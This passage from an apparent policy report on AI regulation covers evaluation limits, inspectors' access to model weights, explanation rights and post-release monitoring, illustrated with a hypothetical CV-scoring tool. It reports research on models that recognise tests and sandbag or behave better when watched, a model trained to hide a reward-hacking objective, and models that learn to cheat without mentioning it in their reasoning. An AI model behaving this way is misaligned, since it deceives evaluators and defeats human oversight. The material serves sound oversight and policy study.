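Once models get nearly every question right, a benchmark can no longer show which of them is more dangerous. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so that benchmark cannot measure any further improvement. OpenAI had reported the same problem in 2025 with its standard test of whether models refuse forbidden requests, saying that the test "no longer provides a useful signal" of small changes in safety.

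Developers can write harder tests, and the Code encourages this by requiring state-of-the-art methods and a new assessment when better methods undermine the old results. But a new test makes it harder to see how fast abilities are growing, unless the developer also runs it on older models. Keeping the questions secret keeps a test useful for longer but prevents outsiders from checking it. The Code suggests giving the test data and code securely to the AI Office, which is a reasonable compromise.

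### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently, for example by hiding an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or by acting more honestly than in ordinary use. The Code requires developers to minimise this risk, but they may not know how large it is. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

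Suppose a model deceives its users in 2% of real tasks but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, which it does 90% of the time. In 500 test tasks, evaluators would expect to see one deception instead of ten, and they would have a 37% chance of seeing none. Running more tests of the same kind would make them more likely to see at least one, but the measured rate would still be only a tenth of the true one.

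Evaluators can make their tests more like real work, check the model's written reasoning for signs that it has identified a possible test, and compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. None of these methods is conclusive, because a model may detect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Detection affects tests of tendencies more than tests like the one in which Astra found two new flaws, because a working attack shows that the model has the ability, although a failure to produce one may mean that the model is hiding it.

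### Too little time

The Code gives 20 business days only as an example of an appropriate period for outside testing, so a developer can argue that a familiar test needs less. Twenty days is short for a large trial with human participants but long compared with the time between releases. Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and announced Fable 5.2 ten weeks later. Four weeks of outside testing would take up 40% of that interval, and a company that found a problem in the last week would face commercial pressure to release the model anyway.

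Evaluators could start earlier by testing an unfinished version of the model. That would give them more time to design tests and find the most serious problems while the developer can still fix them easily. But further training can change a model's abilities and tendencies, so evaluators would have to repeat at least the most important tests on the final version.

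## How far the duties reach inside the model

Tests show how a model behaves on the inputs that testers choose, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. An inspector who can examine the model's internals may learn more. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand almost any kind of access to a general-purpose model, including its weights. But none of the laws compared here requires a developer to explain how the network inside its model arrives at an answer.

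### Five levels of access

An inspector with the least access sees only outputs, such as the CV tool's scores. With a little more access, the inspector also sees the probabilities behind each word and the reasoning trace, the text that many models write while working towards an answer. If the language model gives a CV 71 points, the probabilities may show that 64 was almost as likely.

The weights and activations lie deeper inside the model. Weights are the numbers set by training, and activations are the intermediate values the model calculates as it processes a particular CV. Anyone who holds the weights can also alter or retrain the model. Source code is the program people wrote to train and run the model. Training data is the material the model learned from, and records are the developer's files, logs and test reports.

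| Level of access | Duties and powers that reach it |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Instructions for deployers (Article 13); explanations for people affected by a decision (Article 86 and data protection law); test results in American transparency reports |
| Probabilities and reasoning traces | Evaluators under the Code of Practice, as appropriate; Commission evaluations of general-purpose models (Article 92) |
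| Weights and activations | Notified bodies, as a last resort (Annex VII); Commission evaluations; evaluators under the Code, who may need activations |
| Source code | National authorities, and the AI Office for systems it supervises, as a last resort (Article 74(13)); Commission evaluations |
| Training data and records | National authorities, the AI Office and notified bodies; Commission requests to model providers (Article 91); technical files; public summaries of training content; American safety frameworks |

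An inspector can examine these levels in any order. For example, they can read a company's training records without examining the weights. The AI Act also makes data much easier to obtain than code. Access between the seller of the CV tool and its supplier depends on their contract.

### Explanations for employers and applicants

Suppose the CV tool gives an applicant 62 points, the bank's recruiters read only applications that score 70 or more, and the applicant is rejected. Both the recruiters and the applicant may want to know what the 62 means.

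According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the seller's instructions to the bank must describe, "where applicable", any features that help to explain the tool's output. If the tool has no such features, the seller may have nothing to describe under that clause, but must still make the scores interpretable. The seller could explain that the score measures how well a CV matches the advertised requirements, and that a gap of less than four points means little. An engineering guide, *Transparency and Provision of Information*, recommends explainability techniques for this article, such as programs that estimate which parts of a CV influenced the score, but the article does not prescribe any technique.

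Article 86 gives the applicant a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies to every use in Annex III except critical infrastructure. The bank must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. For example, it could say that its recruiters read only applications above 70 points, and that the applicant scored lower mainly because the CV showed no experience with mortgages. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. That would rule out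 a reply that mentions only "a range of factors".

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* page, which predates the European Union's July amendment, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date of this right. The amendment did not move that date, but it postponed the rules that classify a hiring tool as high-risk until 2 December 2027, so job applicants probably cannot use the right before then. The amendment also exempts older systems, so if a bank uses an unchanged tool from 2027 to reject someone in 2029, that person might have no right to an explanation under the Act.

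### The ruling on credit scores

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already contains a similar one. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 may therefore have limited practical effect. The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, while Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of a system's output. The 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment reduces this difference, because the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision when the company receiving the score relied heavily on it.

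The main ruling on what such an explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer a poor credit risk. When the customer asked for the logic behind the rating, Dun & Bradstreet disclosed little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it provided even suggested that the customer's credit standing was very good.

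A court-appointed expert in Vienna thought that the firm should disclose the customer's data, the formula, the value it gave to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought it should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's own score, so that the customer could check this information.

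The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result.

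By this reasoning, a company would explain nothing by sending the applicant a language model's billions of weights. Article 13, Article 86 and the GDPR require an account of the decision that the reader can understand, but not an account of the network's internal computation.

The seller can produce the kind of explanation the court suggested from outputs alone, by changing one fact in the CV, running the tool again and comparing the scores. But it should also test changes together. Suppose a Spanish degree would raise the applicant's score from 62 to 67, and filling a career gap would raise it to 66. Neither change alone reaches the cut-off of 70, but both together bring the score to 71. If the seller tested only one change at a time, it would wrongly tell the applicant that neither fact had affected the outcome. The seller should also score the original CV more than once, as in the robustness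 test.

The ruling's most demanding requirement is that the explanation describe what was "actually applied". A plausible explanation of the score is not enough if the tool worked differently. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the actual rating, including why that rating differed from the one it had disclosed. The seller of the CV tool could not safely ask the language model why it gave 62 points and forward the reply, because the reply might not describe what produced the score.

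The court also ruled that if a company considers part of an explanation a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. It said a country cannot decide the question in advance, as Austrian law had done by generally excluding access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

### Standards on explanation

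Three published standards could help the seller to prepare explanations, but none of them yet gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) describes methods for explaining AI systems and matches them to the needs of groups such as users, developers and policymakers. It covers methods that look inside a model and methods that need only its outputs. As guidance, it sets no minimum quality for an explanation.

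ISO/IEC 12792 sets out a common vocabulary for the information a company might disclose about a system, such as its purpose, data and limitations. This helps buyers compare suppliers' documents, but each supplier still decides how much to disclose.

IEEE 7001 comes closest to a test, defining levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users, certifiers and accident investigators. For users, level 1 requires only written information about how a system works. At level 3, users can ask the system for a brief explanation of what it has just done, and at level 4 they can ask what it would do in a different situation. The CV tool could reach level 3 by displaying reasons beside each score. An assessor could confirm that the feature exists, but would need separate tests to check whether the reasons were true.

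### What officials may open

Officials have much stronger rights than applicants. The European Commission's *Article 74* page covers national authorities, its *Annex VII* page covers notified bodies, and its *Article 91* and *Article 92* pages cover the powers over general-purpose models.

| Who may ask | For what | When | Protection of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| National market surveillance authorities | Documentation and data sets of high-risk systems | Where relevant and necessary for their tasks | Confidentiality duty in Article 78 |
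| The same authorities | Source code | On a reasoned request, if the code is necessary and other checks have failed or run out | The same |
| Notified bodies | Data sets | Where relevant and necessary for the assessment | Security safeguards for remote access |
| The same bodies | Trained models and their parameters | On a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have failed | EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets |
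| AI Office, for systems it supervises | The same as national authorities, plus explanations from the company | Even before it opens an investigation | Information used only for the purposes of the Act |
| Commission, for general-purpose models | Documents and information | To assess compliance | Duty to protect business secrets |
| The same | The model itself, including code and weights | If the documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk | Experts bound to confidentiality and security rules |

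Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain documents about high-risk systems. Since the July amendment, they request these documents through the market surveillance authority, which must ask the company for them if necessary.

Suppose a national authority suspects that the CV tool discriminates by age. It could ask the seller for the technical file and the 1,000 test applications, then run its own pairs of CVs. If the results were still unclear, it could make a reasoned request for the source code. The code would show how the tool extracts text, which prompt it sends to the language model and how it turns the reply into a score. It might contain a rule that penalises old qualifications, but it would not show why the model itself gives older applicants lower scores.

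Article 74(13), which covers national authorities' access, mentions source code but not weights. This is an odd omission, because the behaviour of modern systems depends mostly on weights. The authorities could try to obtain them through their general powers over products, which include access to embedded software and reverse engineering. Notified bodies have a clearer right to see weights, because Annex VII mentions trained models and parameters, though not source code. However, notified bodies do not assess hiring tools.

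The seller does not hold the rented model's weights. If the authority cannot get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office for it under Article 75. The office must reply within 30 days with whatever information it considers relevant to whether the tool complies, but the authority would not receive the model itself.

### Evaluations by the Commission

Christoph explains that the Commission's powers over general-purpose models escalate. The Commission starts by requesting documents and, if these are not enough, can evaluate the model. Before an evaluation, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, and may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its testing and safeguards. The Commission can fine a developer as much for refusing access as for breaching Article 55.

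The Act itself mentions only programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The detail is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It allows the Commission to request:

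- the model's weights and source code
- access to the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction
- every level of access that the company's own employees have

The last two items would normally cover activations and reasoning traces, although the regulation does not name either. The request must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission could not demand weights just to check whether a form was complete. The Commission can also specify minimum speed and capacity, so that a developer cannot comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of tests.

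The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging of the Commission's access, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A company that could read the test questions in the logs could train its model to pass them or prepare a defence before the results were known. But logs help to detect theft, so switching them off makes the evaluators' security more important.

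The regulation requires outside experts to maintain security protocols and keep what they learn confidential. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership and staff, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, probably a necessary allowance because many people who know how to inspect a frontier model have worked for a company that makes one. The developer can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the expert's independence comes into serious doubt.

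Companies also have to defend themselves without seeing everything in the Commission's file. If the file on a developer contains a rival's training methods, the developer sees a redacted version. A limited number of outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full text on its behalf, but they may not pass it on. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold documents even from them.

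### The AI Office's new powers over systems

The July amendment added Article 75a, which sets out the AI Office's powers over the AI systems it supervises, including those built into very large online platforms. If the language-model developer also sold the CV tool, the AI Office could order the developer to provide "access to, and explanations relating to" the tool.

This is the closest the Act comes to a duty to explain a system's workings to an official, but it does not specify how deep the explanation must go. The office could ask why the tool gives older applicants lower scores, but if the developer did not know, it could not answer even if ordered to. The office could still make the developer hand over the tests it had run and let officials run others.

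The office can ask for information by simple request, which a company may decline, or by a binding decision. It can fine a company for a misleading reply to either. It can also inspect premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to keep data. For some breaches it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. Its power to demand remote access is likely to matter more than inspections, because an inspection in Dublin would be of limited use if the engineers and servers were in California.

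Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, describes arrangements like these as "qualified transparency", in which expert bodies bound to confidentiality see the secrets but the public does not. This answers the objection that openness would help competitors. Söderlund identifies two weaknesses. Most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves, so these rights may go unused before a system is sold. Even officials who obtain everything may be unable to understand a complex network.

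### The American laws

California's SB 53 gives no official a comparable right to look inside a model. Large developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights, but they do not have to show the weights to anyone. New York and Illinois also rely mainly on developers' own documents and reports.

The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may reach further. An auditor has to see internal records to check whether a company followed its framework. If the company promised in its framework to run a test before each release, a dated test report and an interview with the tester may be enough. To judge whether the test was any good, the auditor might also need to run the model.

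State prosecutors can obtain internal documents through a lawsuit, as California's attorney general may do in the case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. But the harm has usually happened by then, and a court decides what the company must hand over.

### What inspectors gain from access

The best-known argument for deeper access is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), in which Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors who can only send questions to a model may miss serious problems. With the weights, auditors can calculate which changes to an input would most affect the output, instead of guessing. They can also fine-tune the model to test for abilities that its normal responses don't reveal. Training records and internal test results help them decide where to look. Casper and colleagues suggested secure ways to give this access, such as letting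 auditors work on a developer's premises without copying the weights.

The Commission's July 2026 rules allow nearly everything on that list, but only for the Commission's own evaluations. Evaluators whom a developer hires under the Code of Practice should get the access required for their tests, which may include access to activations and reasoning traces, but the developer has a large say in what is required.

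An experiment at Anthropic gave this argument some empirical support. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

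This result fits Casper's argument, but the sample is small. If exactly one of four equally capable teams was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with less access. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Finding a suspicious pattern in the data may be easier than finding its effects in the network.

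A study of hiring better shows what a model's internals can add to compliance. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks asked several language models to decide which applicants to interview. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, the models favoured Black and female applicants, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points. Instructions not to discriminate did not reliably remove this bias, and the models' written reasoning did not reveal it.

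For the models with open weights, Karvonen and Marks then changed the activations while the models were running:

1. They gave a model texts that differed in race or gender and recorded its activations, each of which is a long list of numbers, h.
2. They compared the groups' activations to find a direction, v, that tracked race or gender.
3. As the model processed each CV, they replaced the part of the activation that lay along this direction with a neutral value, m.

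If v has length 1, the new activation is:

h′ = h + (m − h · v)v

The term h · v measures how far the activation points in the direction associated with an attribute such as gender. The change sets this value to m for every applicant and leaves the rest of the activation the same. The differences in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point and always stayed below 2.5, with little loss of general performance.

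The seller of the CV tool could try this with an open-weight model but not with one it rents through an API. Karvonen and Marks still relied on outputs to show that the correction worked. Interview rates had become more equal, which an official could check without understanding the activations. Other traits could still influence the score through directions nobody had looked for.

### The case against requiring it

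These results support a right of access for inspectors, but a duty on developers to explain their models' internal workings would be harder to justify.

An explanation can be easy to read and still be false. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into questions and looked for cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. In those cases, only 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces mentioned the hint, compared with 39% of DeepSeek R1's. The rates may differ for newer models, but an inspector cannot assume that a trace contains every reason for an answer. Age may have affected the CV tool's score even if the tool's reasoning never mentions it.

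A legal duty could also make a model's reasoning traces less useful. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a model penalised for writing about cheating could learn to cheat without writing about it. Developers who expected a regulator to judge their models' reasoning would have a reason to train it to look harmless. A rule that protected inspectors' access to the traces without penalising developers for their contents would carry less of this risk.

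Examining a model's activations avoids having to trust what it writes, but the methods were still unreliable in published work. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and gained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their method was useful for research, and it revealed steps that the model left out when explaining its own working. But the Commission expects tests in harmonised standards to be reproducible, and two laboratories could reasonably disagree about what a trace means. If the law required traces today, companies might produce convincing diagrams that nobody could check.

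Developers also object on security grounds. Every copy of the weights is another opportunity for theft, and a stolen model can run without its safeguards. This is a strong argument against sending weights to dozens of auditors and national agencies. It is weaker against supervised access on the developer's own machines, because employees already have such access.

Supporters of a mandate can reply that the methods will mature faster if companies have to use them. A narrower rule might achieve much of the same effect. If a developer used evidence from inside a model to argue that the model was safe, the rule could require the developer to give inspectors the data and tools to repeat the analysis. The developer would not have to produce such evidence when behavioural tests answered the question better, as they do for most complaints about a hiring tool.

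## Monitoring after release

Suppose a developer tests an AI system 10,000 times and it never fails. If p is the chance of failure in one trial, the chance of 10,000 trials without a failure is:

(1 − p)^10,000

This falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, so the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is no higher than 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce about 30,000 failures.

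The calculation also assumes that real use resembles the tests. For the CV tool, that may soon stop being true if applicants start writing their CVs with chatbots, the bank begins hiring for new kinds of job, or the supplier replaces the language model. The AI Act therefore requires the companies that sell and use high-risk systems to keep monitoring them, and the Code of Practice contains a similar commitment for the most capable general-purpose models.

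### Logs and reports from deployers

Under Article 12 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help companies spot risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring, and let deployers follow how the system is working. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, where they must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified each match. The seller of the CV tool therefore has to decide what to record. A useful entry might contain the time, the score, the versions of the tool and the language model, and whether a recruiter overruled the score. Without the version numbers, the seller could not tell whether a run of odd scores began when the supplier updated the model.

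Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months is short for a hiring tool. If the bank hires someone in January 2028 and first appraises their work in January 2029, the log of their score may have been deleted in July 2028. The seller could argue that a longer period suits the tool's purpose, but data protection law requires the seller to delete personal data it no longer needs. It could keep the scores and version numbers under pseudonyms and delete the CVs.

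The bank must monitor the tool according to the seller's instructions and, where relevant, report what it finds to the seller. If it has reason to think the tool endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the seller and the authorities without undue delay and stop using the tool. A separate, faster procedure applies to serious incidents. Under Article 26, financial institutions count as meeting the general monitoring duty if they follow the internal governance rules in financial services law. Those rules exist mainly to keep banks sound, so a bank could follow them and still overlook unfair hiring.

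Reports from deployers are valuable because each deployer sees only a few failures. If twelve banks each notice that the same system has misread one CV, each may dismiss the error as a fluke. The seller can recognise the pattern only if the banks report these errors.

### The provider's monitoring plan

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect, document and analyse data on its performance "actively and systematically" throughout its life, so waiting for complaints is not enough. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and the provider must be able to use them to judge whether the system still meets the requirements on matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The effort should be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which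 for the CV tool could include the chatbots that applicants use. Police forces do not have to hand over sensitive operational data.

The provider must base this work on a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical file and so must exist before the first sale. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template and a list of required contents by 2 February 2026. The July 2026 amendment replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. According to the amendment's preamble, the template is voluntary and providers will have more flexibility to design monitoring that suits their organisation.

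A medical scanner and a hiring tool need different plans, so the change is sensible in principle. But the guidance is due only three months before the duty starts for hiring tools, and officials will have no common list to compare plans against. The drafting is also untidy. Makers of products such as medical devices may add the AI Act's elements to their existing monitoring plans, but the paragraph allowing this still refers to "using the template".

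Meanwhile, the seller could start from the voluntary frameworks. NIST's risk framework recommends monitoring how a system functions and behaves in production, and having a plan that covers user feedback, ways to appeal against or override a result, incident response, changes and eventual retirement. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a certified company to decide what it will monitor, how and when. Its controls include monitoring performance, making repairs and updates, and keeping event logs at least while the system is in use. Both would help the seller organise the work, but neither specifies how many errors are acceptable.

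### When the monitoring duty starts

The July amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 19 and 26 and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. It did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 72. Read on its own, Article 72 has applied since 2 August 2026.

In slides for member states from December 2025, *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), the European Commission explained that no system counts as high-risk while the classification rules do not apply. It added that duties elsewhere in the Act may already apply, but "do not yet have practical effect" because nobody is subject to them. The slides concerned the Commission's original proposal and used Article 86 as their example, but the final amendment postpones the same three sections, and the reasoning applies equally to Article 72. According to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on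 Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines on classification also treat Article 6, the main classification rule, as postponed.

The seller therefore probably has no monitoring duty under the Act until 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that the Commission's view does not bind the courts, but it is hard to see how a company could monitor a high-risk system before any system is high-risk.

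The exemption for older systems leaves a larger gap because it covers the whole regulation, including Article 72. The seller would not have to monitor an exempt tool, even though an unchanged tool is particularly likely to go out of date as applicants and jobs change.

### Checking for drift

Engineers call a gradual change in a system's inputs or performance "drift". Suppose recruiters read 400 randomly chosen applications each week without seeing the tool's output, and note who meets the job's minimum requirements. The seller then counts how often the tool got this wrong. The tool's normal error rate is 5%, so the seller expects 20 errors a week. Chance alone will make the count vary, with a standard deviation of:

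√(400 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 4.36 errors

A common rule is to raise an alarm when the count is more than three standard deviations above normal:

20 + 3 × 4.36 ≈ 33.1 errors, or 8.3% of 400

The alarm therefore sounds at 34 errors. If nothing is wrong, this happens about once every nine years.

If the true error rate rises to 7%, the seller should expect 28 errors a week, which is still below the limit. The count will reach 34 in only about one week in seven, so the first alarm will take seven weeks on average, and there is about a one-in-three chance of no alarm in that time. If the tool handles 50,000 applications a week, it will make about 7,000 extra mistakes in seven weeks.

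If the limit were lowered to trigger an alarm at 29 errors, the seller would notice the rise in nearly half of all weeks, but would also get a false alarm about every seven months. The seller could instead add up four weeks of results. By the same three-sigma rule, the limit for 1,600 cases is 107 errors, or 6.7%. After four weeks at the higher rate, the combined count has about a 70% chance of crossing its limit, while four separate weekly checks at the original limit have a 46% chance of raising at least one alarm.

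The combined four-week count is slower to detect a sudden failure. If the error rate jumps to 10%, the weekly check has an 86% chance of catching it in the first week, compared with about 25% for the combined count. The seller should run both, and should also check groups of applicants separately. If 20 of the 400 applicants are over 55 and their error rate rises from 5% to 25%, the total rises by only four errors, far too few to trigger an alarm.

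These checks take little computation, but recruiters must spend time producing the labels, the correct answers against which the seller compares the tool's output. At three minutes per application, labelling 400 applications takes 20 hours every week.

### Late and missing answers

The bank can use the recruiters' labels to check whether the tool recognised people's qualifications, but not whether it favoured the people who would do the job best. It learns how well the people it hires do the job about a year later, and never learns how well the people it rejects would have done. All 50 new employees might do well even if the tool had turned away 100 better candidates.

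While it waits for better evidence, the seller can watch for indirect signs of trouble:

| What the seller watches | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming CVs | New formats, languages or occupations | A change in which skills the job needs |
| The tool's scores | A sudden shift in the average or in who reaches the shortlist | Errors that cancel each other out |
| The same test CVs, scored every week | A change in the model, prompt or software | A change in the applicants |
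| Complaints and overruled scores | Mistakes that people notice | Good candidates whose CVs nobody reads |
| Interviews with a few low-ranked applicants | Whether the tool rejects good candidates | Rare problems, because the numbers are small |

Such signs are easy to misread. A popular new CV template could alter most of the incoming files without changing any decision. Conversely, if the bank moved its customer service from branches to telephones, different applicants would make good employees. The tool would then get worse even though its inputs and scores stayed the same.

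A monitoring plan that tracks only accuracy can also miss problems. In Ferrario's example, a provider retrained a hospital system overnight. Its accuracy held steady, but clinicians reviewing patients' charts found that its explanations had become circular and were no longer useful in conversations with families.

### Corrections and new assessments

If the seller has reason to think that its tool no longer meets the requirements, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool, as necessary, and to inform its customers. If the tool endangers people's health, safety or rights, the seller must also investigate the causes with any deployer that reported the problem, and inform the authorities. The seller can easily disable software that runs on its own servers, but it needs customers' cooperation when they run the software on theirs.

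Some corrections are themselves substantial modifications: unforeseen changes that affect compliance or alter the system's purpose, and so require a new conformity assessment. In four typical cases, the likely answers are:

- **The applicants change but the tool does not.** This is not a modification, because nobody has changed the system. The seller may still have to correct the tool.
- **The seller revises its prompts every month, as planned in the technical file.** The seller does not need a new assessment if each revision stays within the limits it set.
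- **The supplier replaces the language model without warning.** The seller has to repeat its tests, and needs a new assessment if the replacement affects compliance.
- **The bank uses the tool to choose which employees to dismiss.** Because the bank changed the purpose, it becomes the provider and has to carry out a new assessment.

The third case may be hard to spot. *Silent Updates* (2026) cites a 2025 report that found that disclosure after release was one of model providers' weakest areas. The paper also examines companies that host other developers' models, and whether documents about a model can be reliably connected to the system that is running. The seller can detect many unannounced changes by scoring its fixed set of CVs every week.

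For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical file. The US Congress adopted a similar rule for medical devices in December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its device application. The FDA's guidance on AI devices recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

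For instance, the maker of the melanoma app could get permission to retrain it on photos from new phone cameras, as long as the app still finds at least 90% of melanomas in a fixed set of test photos. The maker would need to apply again before offering the app for a different disease.

Both systems reward deciding on the tests before making the change. They differ mainly in who approves the plan. The FDA reviews a device maker's plan before the device goes on sale, but a European seller of a hiring tool assesses its own. The seller might therefore be tempted to write a plan so broad that almost any update fits it, and an official may not read it until something has gone wrong.

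### The Code's commitment on general-purpose models

Article 72 covers high-risk systems, not the models inside them. For models with systemic risk, Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to gather information on what a model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has. They use this information to judge whether the risks are still acceptable and whether to update the Model Report. They must also make their best efforts to collect information that helps them forecast when a model will reach the next risk tier. Signatories that offer their own products built on the model, such as a chatbot, must monitor the model in those products too.

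The measure lists eleven example methods, which signatories must consider, though they need not adopt all of them. The methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of how people use the model. Another is monitoring what outsiders cannot see, such as hidden reasoning traces. Under Measure 1.2, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the results help determine whether the developer must assess the risks more deeply or repeat the full assessment.

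Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, its reasoning traces, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not train their models on the evaluators' tests without the evaluators' permission. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on matters such as user data and responsible disclosure, and can normally delay publication of those evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days.

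This is a strong commitment because outsiders can keep looking for problems after the developer's own tests end. Its weakness is that the developer writes the selection criteria and initially judges how many evaluators are "adequate". The access requirement also does not apply to a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

### What developers can see

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides monitoring data into three categories: how companies integrate and use a model, how people use the resulting applications, and what impacts and incidents follow. In the hiring example, the model's developer may see the prompts and CVs, the seller sees the scores from all its customers, and only the bank knows whom it rejected. None of them alone could establish that a model update in March led banks to reject older mortgage advisers in April.

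A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor its use most closely. It can detect malicious prompts and block illegal outputs as they occur, as *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) explains in discussing AI-generated sexual abuse images. But this monitoring raises privacy concerns, because people also discuss their health, work and relationships with chatbots, and some business customers insist that the developer keep none of their data.

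*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes a compromise for cloud services, in which a program keeps and inspects logs only when a very precise filter detects a particular kind of misuse. The filter needs that precision because misuse is rare. Suppose 1 in 100,000 conversations is dangerous, and a filter catches 99% of those but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In 100 million conversations, it would correctly flag 990 and wrongly flag about 100,000, so staff would read about 100 harmless conversations for every dangerous one.

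Cloud companies could instead look for unusual patterns of computing use without reading any content. This might reveal someone using a model to search huge amounts of code for security flaws. It would fail if legitimate customers used as much computing power, and it would not detect dangerous requests that need only a short answer. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* doubts that monitoring content on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable, even with techniques to protect privacy.

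According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), once someone downloads an open-weight model, its developer cannot take it back and has no central point from which to observe how people use, adapt or redistribute it. The developer can ask people for contact details and make them accept rules before they download the model, but this records only who obtained it, not what they did with it.

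The developer can still gather some indirect evidence by examining modified versions that people publish, sharing warnings with other companies, and studying misuse of similar models that companies host themselves. It can also try to make copies traceable. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes watermark patterns that developers embed in the weights, and methods for working out whether one model is a fine-tuned version of another. These techniques could help trace a harmful model to its origin, but they require a copy of the model or its output and cannot be used to detect what someone does in private. Watermarks are also harder to preserve in a model that anyone can alter.

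The Code does not exempt open-weight developers from monitoring, and they can use several of its example methods, such as searching software repositories and malware. But a developer that can learn so little after release has more reason to be cautious beforehand. It could first offer the model only through its own servers, watch how people use it, and then decide whether to publish the weights. The Code gives this as an example of a safety measure.

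### Evidence that companies monitor

Most of the evidence comes from systems that failed in public. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) used automated text analysis to look for signs of Article 72-style monitoring in reports on 480 AI incidents from 2020 to 2026. It found no evidence of such monitoring in the reports on 77.1% of the incidents. Companies' internal monitoring detected only 24 incidents (5%), and the rest came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court cases. The system was recalled, suspended or removed in 57.5% of incidents, but mostly after the harm had occurred and under outside pressure.

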